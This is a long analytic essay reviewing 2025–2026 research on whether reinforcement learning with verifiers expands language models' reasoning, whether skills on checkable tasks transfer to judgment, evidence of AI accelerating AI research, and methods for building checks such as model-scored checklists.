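Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared each trained model with the model it had started from, mostly using openly available models that other groups had trained with verifiers. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

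They also ran the training themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems with the base model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

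The loss at 256 attempts is small compared with the gain at one attempt. On new problems, most of the gain came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss came later, so training too long on the same 2,000 problems may have caused part of the loss. Five other training algorithms produced similar results.

The base model may have reached some right answers by luck. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the answer to about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues removed the problems from the 2024 exam that the base model could guess without reasoning, then checked the reasoning behind its right answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had found at least one sound derivation in five of six clear cases, and the trained model in four of six. The same crossover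 appeared in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass a test suite.

The trained model rarely solved a problem the base model had missed. On the 30 problems of the 2024 exam, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 19, and all 19 were among the 23.

Network size did not limit the models trained with reinforcement learning. A model of the same size, trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every point on the curve. So a network of 7 billion parameters can learn more mathematics than this one learned in pretraining, but these reinforcement learning runs did not add it.

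### What reweighting can do

A formal argument seems to explain why. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, consider an idealised form of training that rewards correct answers and penalises drift from the base model. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The best possible trained model is then

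$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts against the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *support* of a model is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. An answer outside the base model's support stays outside, since zero times anything is zero. Inside it, training multiplies every correct answer to a question by the same factor. If the base model is right 1% of the time and training raises this to 90%, each correct answer becomes 90 times as likely, and no new ones appear.

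This proves much less than it seems to, because a base model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so every text is already in its support. Wu and colleagues themselves note that training can make a correct answer common when the base model almost never produced it, without changing the support.

The idealised update also never loses a solution, and they prove that pass@k cannot fall under it at any $k$. In real training pass@k does fall, presumably because one set of parameters has to serve every question and each update uses only a few attempts. If real training differs enough from the idealised update to lose solutions, the idealised update is poor evidence that real training can't gain new ones.

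So, for each problem, Wu and colleagues recorded whether each of the two models succeeded at least once within a fixed number of attempts. Their main case was ProRL, a 2025 method for running reinforcement learning much longer than usual. Its developers, four of whom co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, had reported that it expands what a model can solve. Across 3,404 problems, the second version of the ProRL model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, solved 2,388 that the base model also solved and 48 that the base model did not. Only nine of those 48 were in mathematics. The ProRL model failed on 175 problems that the base model solved.

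Whether the trained model kept its lead over the base model with more attempts depended on the task. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On the boxnet puzzles, the trained model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, at 49% to 35%. On a leg-counting task, the trained model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the base model led by 40% to 30%.

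ProRL updates the reference model during training. The penalty in the formula measures drift from this model, which is normally the one that training started from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that when the developers let a run continue without a reset, scores on programming contests dropped sharply, and that progress stalled in other runs. The developers restored progress by making the latest model the new reference and restarting the optimiser. After each such reset, the formal argument applies again with a stronger $q$.

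Most of the evidence for the objection comes from shorter training runs. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) relays the criticism that studies often stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find anything new. But longer training has had mixed results. When Wu and colleagues trained another small model for 300 steps, its coverage improved on two of six benchmarks during training, but those gains were gone by the end.

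### A small change in the right places

Two studies from 2026 examined what training changes in a model. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on a base model with 1.5 billion parameters and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Most of the change was in roughly ten features near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout: arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas.

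They then added those features to the untrained model's activity by hand. Its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2% under strict marking, which requires the answer in a set format, while the trained model scored 17.5%. The score changed much less under marking that ignored the format, so much of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from putting the answer where the marking program would find it. However, another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

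For a related model of the same size, Du and colleagues collected 29 school-level word problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 random attempts. This is clearly elicitation, but the test was easy because the base model's success rate on these problems averaged 23.5% per attempt, so failure in all 64 would have been surprising.

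*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems, the 120 from four years of AIME. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. If it had only made the base model's likelier answers even more likely, a sampling method that favours those answers should have produced a similar gain, but that method gave no consistent improvement.

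They then let the base model write, substituting the trained model's choice only where the two models' top choices for the next token differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. At 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so the substitutions provided most of the benefit of training while losing less variety.

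The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% taken from the trained model came to about 250 tokens per answer. A club chess player who could take one move in 25 from a grandmaster, at the moments when the two disagreed, would play far better, but we wouldn't say the player had known those moves all along. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own top choice at the same points, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's choices. The base model could have written the better tokens, since it can write any token, but it didn't rank them first.

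### Tools, repeated rounds and a teacher

The results so far come mostly from models that answer in one go. An agent that uses tools can use the result of one search to build the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to $T$ rounds of interaction. The number of rounds matters for a question such as which country a film's director comes from. An agent with one search can find the director or look up a country, but not both, so more attempts at $T=1$ don't help.

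One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that called for searches, then gave it 64 attempts of up to five rounds on each of 100 test problems per category. On questions where the second search depends on the first, the trained agent solved five problems that the base agent never solved, and lost one that the base agent had solved. On mathematics, which was not in the training set, it gained three and lost three. A copy trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions gained three of the problems with dependent searches and lost seven.

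Only six questions with dependent searches changed, with five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five gains in six changes would occur about 11% of the time. Zhai and colleagues argue that the expansion is specific to dependent searches, but questions with two independent searches also had five gains and one loss, so these counts are no evidence that dependence between searches is the reason. The combined ten gains and two losses are better evidence that training on searches widened what the agent could do, since chance alone would produce at least ten gains in twelve changes about 2% of the time.

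*KARL* (2026), a report by Databricks AI Research, describes a larger search agent built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. The researchers trained one version on biomedical questions in three rounds. They scored each answer by the share of expected facts it contained, so they looked at the best score among $k$ attempts. Training raised this best score at every $k$ they tried, and after three rounds, the trained model's best of two attempts beat the base model's best of 16.

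They take this as evidence of new ability. Training may have added some, but 16 attempts are too few to show it. In the two-problem example above, the trained model solves just under 50% of the problems on average within two attempts, and the base model solves 15% within 16, although training made no new problem solvable and left the model unable to solve one it could solve before.

A second result in *KARL* has a similar weakness. After one round of training on a different search task, the model succeeded at least once on 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed all 16 times. But if the base model had a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, it would succeed at least once in a fresh batch of 16 attempts 56% of the time, without any training. The 37.2% figure means little without a comparison to a second batch from the untrained model.

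The largest gains come from a method that gets help from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from the problem that a group of failed attempts teaches GRPO nothing. Each round of their method has three stages:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, which sorts the problems by how many attempts a first success takes.
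2. It learns by imitation from a teacher's written solutions to 20 problems, ten that it barely solves and ten just out of reach.
3. It trains with GRPO on problems chosen to match its new level.

After three rounds, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had gained an average of 9.8 points when allowed 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary training with verifiers had lowered their average by 0.5 points. Of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed, 226 became solvable. By subtraction, 38 problems that the base models had solved were no longer solved after training.

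Because the training also used the teacher's solutions, the result can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, although 20 solutions per round is very little teaching. The base models' scores also look suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues put Qwen3-8B at 0% for a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20% for the 8-billion-parameter base model of the same family. If a short length limit or an awkward prompt held the starting models back, they could have solved some of the 226 problems without the training.

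### Solutions that are there only in a formal sense

Everyone in this dispute draws conclusions from whether a model succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts, but a success is weaker evidence the larger $k$ is. If a base model would solve a problem once in $10^9$ attempts, it contains the solution only in the sense that a random stream of letters does. A billion attempts at 10,000 tokens each would take $10^{13}$ tokens, about as many as Ord estimates were used to pretrain GPT-4.

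Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would produce a right answer. They base their argument on $k$ of 128 or 1,024, which is fair. But no number of attempts marks a natural boundary between having a skill and lacking it, and the tests can't rule out very low success rates. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700 (at 95% confidence). Zhai and colleagues define an agent's boundary as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. If every text has some probability, that definition includes every problem whose answer the agent can write down, so only the practical limit of 64 attempts determines which problems fall outside the boundary.

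Training can also make a very rare solution common by reinforcing the skills it requires, each of which is less rare. Suppose a problem needs five independent skills, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in $10^{10}$ attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce. Now suppose the training set also includes easier problems that need only one skill each. A 1% success rate is enough for training to improve each skill, and if it raises each to 90%, the model will solve the full problem $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. Training would then have produced an ability that the base model lacked in practice, starting from skills it already showed once in a hundred attempts.

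Wu and colleagues hypothesize that this mechanism explains why ProRL improved on some tasks. It also fits the earlier example of star-shaped networks, where practice on an easier version let a small model solve a harder version it had never solved. A single short run on a fixed set of problems leaves little room for this kind of compounding.

### The scale of the evidence, and Go

The experiments are much smaller than the training that the thesis is about. In their longest run, Yue and colleagues scored about 460,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. R1-Zero, itself an old model by now, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on more than ten times as many scored answers. The systems that settled open problems in 2026 came from far larger efforts. Nobody outside the laboratories can run the same test on those systems, because it requires the base model as well as the trained one.

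A larger scale could change the result in either direction. A better base model produces more partial successes for training to build on, but it can also lose more when training narrows its range. The small studies are good evidence that a few hundred steps of ordinary training mostly make a model more reliable at what it could already do, but weak evidence about what 10,000 steps on a stream of new and harder problems would do.

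The objection is false as a general claim about reinforcement learning, because AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and had no pretraining. A defender of the objection could say that random play already contained every game of Go. But if that counts as having the skill, no learner has ever acquired a skill, because with about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, a random player would produce one particular sequence of 75 moves only about once in $10^{180}$ games.

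Yue and colleagues point to two differences between language models and Go programs. A language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs, so it could hardly find a first reward without pretraining. Pretraining makes the model's early attempts sensible, but it also keeps them close to what the model has seen, because attempts that stray far are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

Go had two further advantages. Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent about as good as itself, so wins and losses stayed balanced as it improved. Its network also learned from the search's moves, which were better than the ones it would have picked unaided. Ordinary GRPO on a fixed set of problems has neither advantage, because the problems don't get harder as the model improves, and the model learns only from answers it wrote without help from search.

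## The view that skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to judgment

AlphaGo Zero got all its skill from reinforcement learning, but that skill applied only to Go. What a language model learns this way might apply more widely. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks a model did not train on, caused by training on other tasks. If training on proofs and programs also makes a model better at advising a company or weighing a moral argument, then verifiers can improve judgment even in fields that have no verifier. The fifth step of the thesis, which says such judgment can come only from pretraining, would then be wrong.

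### What a proof and a plan have in common

Suppose a hospital's director asks a model whether to merge two departments. To answer well, the model has to split the question into parts, find the facts that matter, notice that the staffing figures contradict the budget, and abandon a line of thought that leads nowhere. Writing a long proof or a large program takes the same skills. A verifier scores only the final result, but attempts with good planning and error correction pass more often, so training makes both more common. Training also rewards persistence, because an attempt that stops early gets no reward.

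In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, Patel writes that the AI companies' big research bet is that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks, in thousands of different environments, will learn to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Optimists add that researchers in language processing once had a long list of supposedly fundamental problems, and that simply adding computing power solved them.

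The history of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gives this view some support. Developers first debugged them on high-school mathematics and simple programs, as Patel recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and people now use them in many other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that AI progress has sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But all three measures depend on tasks that somebody can mark. They are an index of many benchmarks, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and a set of mathematics tests.

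A made-up example shows how much transfer could improve a model's advice. Suppose the advice is good only if the model does four things correctly: plan the analysis, recall the facts, check for errors, and weigh the considerations. It does each of the first three correctly 70% of the time and the weighing 60% of the time, and the four are independent. Then $0.7^3\times0.6\approx 21\%$ of its advice is good. If training on mathematics and code raises the first three to 95% and leaves the weighing at 60%, the share rises to $0.95^3\times0.6\approx 51\%$. More of this training could not raise the share above 60%, because the model would still get the weighing wrong 40% of the time.

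A human expert who manages each of the four 80% of the time gives good advice in $0.8^4\approx 41\%$ of cases. The trained model would therefore give good advice more often than the expert while remaining worse at the weighing, the part that most deserves to be called judgment. So transfer could refute the thesis for advice as a whole without refuting it for the weighing.

### Transfer from mathematics to other benchmarks

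In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared models trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning with models trained on it through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning improved performance on mathematics, other reasoning benchmarks, and benchmarks that don't require reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning often made models worse on the non-reasoning benchmarks. Huan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 47,000 mathematics examples. Of the models they compared, the resulting model was the best at improving its reasoning while keeping its general ability.

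They then examined the models' internal representations and found that reinforcement learning barely changed them, while fine-tuning changed them more, especially on tasks without reasoning. Reinforcement learning also changed the probabilities of only a few tokens relevant to the task. This fits the finding that a trained model's choices at about 4% of tokens accounted for most of its gain on competition problems.

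A small change explains why mathematics training did so little damage elsewhere. It explains the gains only if the few altered tokens help in many fields, as a phrase that makes the model check its work might. In that case, training on mathematics has brought out a general habit that lets the model use more of what it learned in pretraining. This would complicate both sides' positions, because the knowledge behind the better judgment would still come from pretraining, as the thesis requires, but training with a verifier would have drawn it out in a field where the verifier can't score anything.

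The comparison with fine-tuning shows that reinforcement learning is the safer way to teach mathematics to a model that has other uses. It doesn't show whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to judgment. Even the benchmark tasks without reasoning have answers that somebody can mark, so they are very different from deciding which product a company should drop.

Transfer can be unreliable even between similar tasks. Training on search gave Zhai and colleagues' agent no net improvement in mathematics, and only one of the three kinds of easier network that Prakash and Buvanesh tried helped their small model with the hard kind. Both training sets were narrow, though. The companies are relying on variety, hoping that no single shortcut will work across thousands of environments and that only general skills will.

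### One curve or two

AI companies have records of far larger models. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve". They include abilities that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Ord replied that skills without a verifier are improving less and may plateau at a lower level. He had earlier estimated that a right-or-wrong score carries few bits of information, which is one reason to expect this.

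Three of Anthropic's measurements run from a strict check to something close to judgment:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the code that trains a small model run faster | about 3 times as fast (May 2025) | about 52 times as fast (April 2026) | a timer and correctness checks |
| Complete the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | a Claude model that reads the session |
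| Suggest a better next step than a researcher who was about to take a detour | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | a Claude model that knows how the session ended |

On the first task, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, so the latest model is far beyond human level.

Anthropic reserves the second category for problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure at the start what the answer looks like. But people may still find it easy to recognise a good answer when they see one. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. It takes little judgment to see whether the crashes have stopped. The Claude model that grades the sessions counts one as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections,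 but a user who can't tell good work from bad won't correct the agent.

The third task is the closest to judgment. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which a researcher had chosen a direction that later proved to be a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. The odds that the best model's step beat the researcher's rose from about 1.0 to 1.8 in five months. Over six months, the odds of success on open-ended coding rose from about 0.35 to 3.2. The two measures are too different for an exact comparison, but an increase by a factor of 1.7 on this task and 9 on coding fits Ord's view better than the view that both skills improve along a single curve.

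Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the best model wins 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, it would outdo the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's moves were weak. Favaro and Clark say the test is not a like-for-like comparison with human judgment, and they use it to compare models over time.

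It is even harder to tell from these numbers where the rise will stop. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through 51% and 64% reaches about 75% five months later if its ceiling is 100%, and about 68% if its ceiling is 70%. With 129 moments, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the next model's result could easily fit both curves. Skills with very different limits can appear to follow the same curve for a long time. Favaro and Clark accept that more data and computing power may be unable to produce the judgment of a great researcher, though they think a stall is unlikely.

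Even a long and precise record of this kind would not establish what caused any improvement in judgment. Claude models from different dates differ in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning, and a developer can also train a model directly on fuzzy tasks, using a learned judge. A rising score for judgment is evidence of transfer only if these other explanations are ruled out.

The capabilities we can measure are also a biased sample. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains that developers need benchmarks they can run quickly and automatically, so the benchmarks are restricted to clean tasks with a definite end. Models have matched industry experts on one of OpenAI's benchmarks, but the economic effects remained small.

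### Tests on messier work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure some of what such benchmarks leave out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

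METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A model can evidently clear that bar without being useful to METR's staff. So this skill is improving too, but from a much lower level than coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published about its own researchers' work in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. That order is not what the thesis predicts, because tests and timers can check inference code, while watching over a training run seems to call for at least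 as much judgment. Tasks can be hard for reasons other than a missing verifier, so a low score on messy work may have nothing to do with how checkable the work is.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts from benchmarks with AI companies' internal data. Both are expressed as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. The length extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times what OpenAI found on its own research tasks and 41 times what Google found on its own. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If so little benchmark skill carries over to messier work in the same profession, we should expect even less to carry over to politics or ethics. But Naam's ratios compare estimates made by different methods, so part of the gap may come from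 how each company measures its tasks.

Overall, this evidence favours Ord's view of the current situation. Fuzzier skills are improving but still lag behind those learned on checkable tasks. The evidence is almost no help in predicting whether they will level off at a lower level.

### Patel's doubts in June

In his June essay, Patel asks whether a model trained on a trillion dollars' worth of environments could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice than his own instincts on winning the 1948 Senate race in Texas, or could have built SpaceX if given $100 million in 2002. He calls this an open empirical question and gives one reason for doubt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told him that a model trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. Patel infers that skill doesn't necessarily carry over from short tasks to long ones, let alone from office work to founding a company.

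This is weak evidence, and Patel wonders whether he is reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle at once, which is more mechanical than skill at planning.

Patel argues more broadly that a politician or founder learns from a few experiences that nobody can repeat, so a model needs to learn from little data. Models can do this within a single session, picking up a company's habits from the conversation, but they lose what they learned when the session ends because their parameters haven't changed. He discusses a method called on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model to make the same predictions without the session's history as it makes with it. The method needs no verifier and gives a training signal for each token. On this view, training with verifiers makes a model just competent enough to start a real job, and it learns the rest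 at work.

That would be a way around the thesis, but the model stores in its parameters whatever it concluded during the session, right or wrong. In Patel's sketch for the end of 2027, a user's thumbs up or down after a week decides whether the model keeps the lesson. This is a human rating, so the second step of the thesis applies again, and the user can reward only the quality they recognise.

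### The indirect route through AI research

By November 2026, Patel had found another way around. In *The avalanche that hit math*, Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He hasn't changed his mind about current models, which he still considers worse than people at almost everything. The argument is that they need to be good at only one thing:

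1. AI is passing experts at well-scoped problems that have checks.
2. Most AI research consists of such problems, because a researcher can try a change, train a model and measure whether it got better.
3. So AI can automate most AI research and fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.
4. The resulting systems will learn as generally as people do, and will no longer need a verifier for each new skill.

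If this is right, the thesis is true of today's training methods and will soon matter very little.

The second step, the most original, relies on the fact that an AI company, unlike most mathematicians, mainly wants to know whether a method works. Patel compares AI research to the kind of mathematics current models do best, where enormous persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields turn up solutions that people have overlooked. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that somebody could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because researchers had already identified attention, one of its main ingredients.

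Anthropic has run a small version of such research. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

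### How much faster research has become

Patel's best evidence that the process has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They guess that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

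The published evidence is an index of benchmark scores. In Anthropic's version, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one can still argue from publicly released models alone that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

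Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total to four means methods now contribute three. Better methods require both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she suggests about ten today because the easiest ideas are already gone. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at twelve.

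All of this concerns well-specified tasks, where a defender of the thesis would expect the fastest progress. METR calls the link between these tasks and broader ability uncertain. The assessment supports Patel's third step but gives no direct evidence for the fourth. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it might soon.

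### Objections to the indirect route

Jim, a reader who uses AI in his job every day, told Patel that he sees nothing like this at work. Patel agrees with him about the job, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be Patel's video editor. Patel's forecast depends on AI research being an exception, so how AI does in other jobs is weak evidence against it.

Cindy Wu objects that somebody has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it, and she argues that turning fuzzy goals into measures that a model can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from 1700 or earlier can work out general relativity. He adds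 that general improvements show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and the same design turned out to be good at producing images.

Wu also doubts that AI can supply the training data. Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 for Patel's team and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text, which Patel says machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field.

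His measures don't fully answer Wu. Predicting held-back text measures how well a model imitates the people who wrote it, including their mistakes, so a better score needn't mean better judgment. The other measures are checkable tasks, so the question of transfer arises again when AI researchers use them to select systems. A system selected for its success at games and open problems may or may not have good judgment about a merger. METR's finding about evaluations also supports Wu, because models are still weak at designing good evaluations, the step she considers hardest.

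The learning measure is more promising than the rest. A system that masters any new game in an hour is showing skill at learning, the same ability people use to get better at politics from a handful of elections. A verifier could select for fast learning in games, and the system could then use that ability where no verifier exists. It would still depend on feedback from the world, and a fast learner can quickly draw the wrong lesson from an ambiguous election result.

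Informed people disagree widely about the timing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation in which the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### What a decisive test would need

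Anthropic's next-step test has one feature of a good transfer test. The model faced a fuzzy task, but the judge could use the rest of the session, which the model couldn't see, to tell which choice was better. Researchers can build similar tests from records of which of two research projects produced a result, which reorganisation a company reversed, or which clause of a contract led to a dispute. The outcomes must be more recent than the pretraining data, or the model may remember them.

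The other requirement is that the models differ only in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Researchers would take one base model and teach two copies to answer questions in the same format. They would then train one copy with verifiers on mathematics and code, excluding anything similar to the test questions. Both copies need the same limit on response length, since longer responses alone could otherwise explain a gain. If the copy without verifier training catches up when prompted to plan and check its work, the training has made the model do by default what it could already do when prompted.

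The test would need about 1,600 questions for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points around a score of 50%. Fewer would be enough if both copies answered the same questions and tended to succeed on the same ones. With 129 questions, the difference would have to be about 17 points to be detected as reliably.

Scoring the trained copy at several stages would also help test Ord's prediction. If its judgment keeps improving for as long as its mathematics does, that supports the single curve. If its judgment stops improving while its mathematics continues to improve, then judgment needs something that checkable practice doesn't supply. Having human experts answer the same questions would show whether the model's judgment had passed theirs before it stopped improving.

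## The view that checks can be built where none exist

Developers wouldn't have to rely on transfer if they could score judgment directly. Many of the checks that models train on exist only because somebody built them, whereas the thesis treats verifiability as a fixed property of a field. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From RLVR to RLSVR* that people can make a task verifiable by changing it in the right way. If that holds for judgment, the fifth step of the argument omits an alternative, and the range of tasks that can be scored automatically grows whenever somebody invents a new check.

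A check is easiest to build when the builder already knows a solution. *AutoGym* (2026) describes a system that starts from a blueprint of the solution and builds the task, its environment and its verifiers together. Nobody has such a blueprint for excellent advice on a merger, so checks for tasks that require judgment need a different starting point.

### Checklists scored by a model

One approach is to break a vague question into narrow ones. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tried this on instruction following:

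1. Before training, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. A learned judge decides, for each answer, whether it meets each requirement.
4. The reward is the share of requirements that the judge accepts, and GRPO uses it like any other score.

Suppose an answer must consist of three bullet points, name Paris and avoid the word "travel". If it meets two of these requirements, it scores 2/3. With pass-or-fail scoring it would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from it.

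Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Its score rose from 73.9% to 85.0%, a gain of 11.1 points, although the training used only learned judgments. Training on exact checks reached 88.9%. In shorter runs, they varied the judge and the source of the checklists:

| Source of the checklists | IFEval with a 20-billion-parameter judge | IFEval with a 120-billion-parameter judge |
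|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Exact checks reached 87.2% in runs of this length. The larger judge added nearly six points when the checklists were poor and less than one when they were perfect, so a good checklist makes judging easier.

These results show that many small judgments can add up to a useful reward, but the task suited the method. An IFEval prompt already lists its requirements, and an answer that meets them all is right by definition. A merger plan, however, can cover staffing, cost and timing and still be bad. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes a case of this kind. A strong judge applied a rubric (a list of marking criteria) without becoming less accurate during training, yet judges who compared the answers without the rubric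 preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge could not have fixed this, because the fault was in the rubric.

Marking against a rubric is also noisy when the work is complex. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well leading models judge research reports and coding projects against detailed rubrics, and found substantial errors. A majority vote over repeated judgments helped, but each extra vote helped less than the one before.

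### Tasks with a hidden answer

Wang and colleagues had a different idea, which was to plant an answer in a task that doesn't have one. Their method, SpyRL, borrows from a party game. For summaries, it works like this:

1. The environment picks a document and secretly makes one of five players the spy.
2. Four players receive the whole document, and the spy receives a copy with 20% of it masked.
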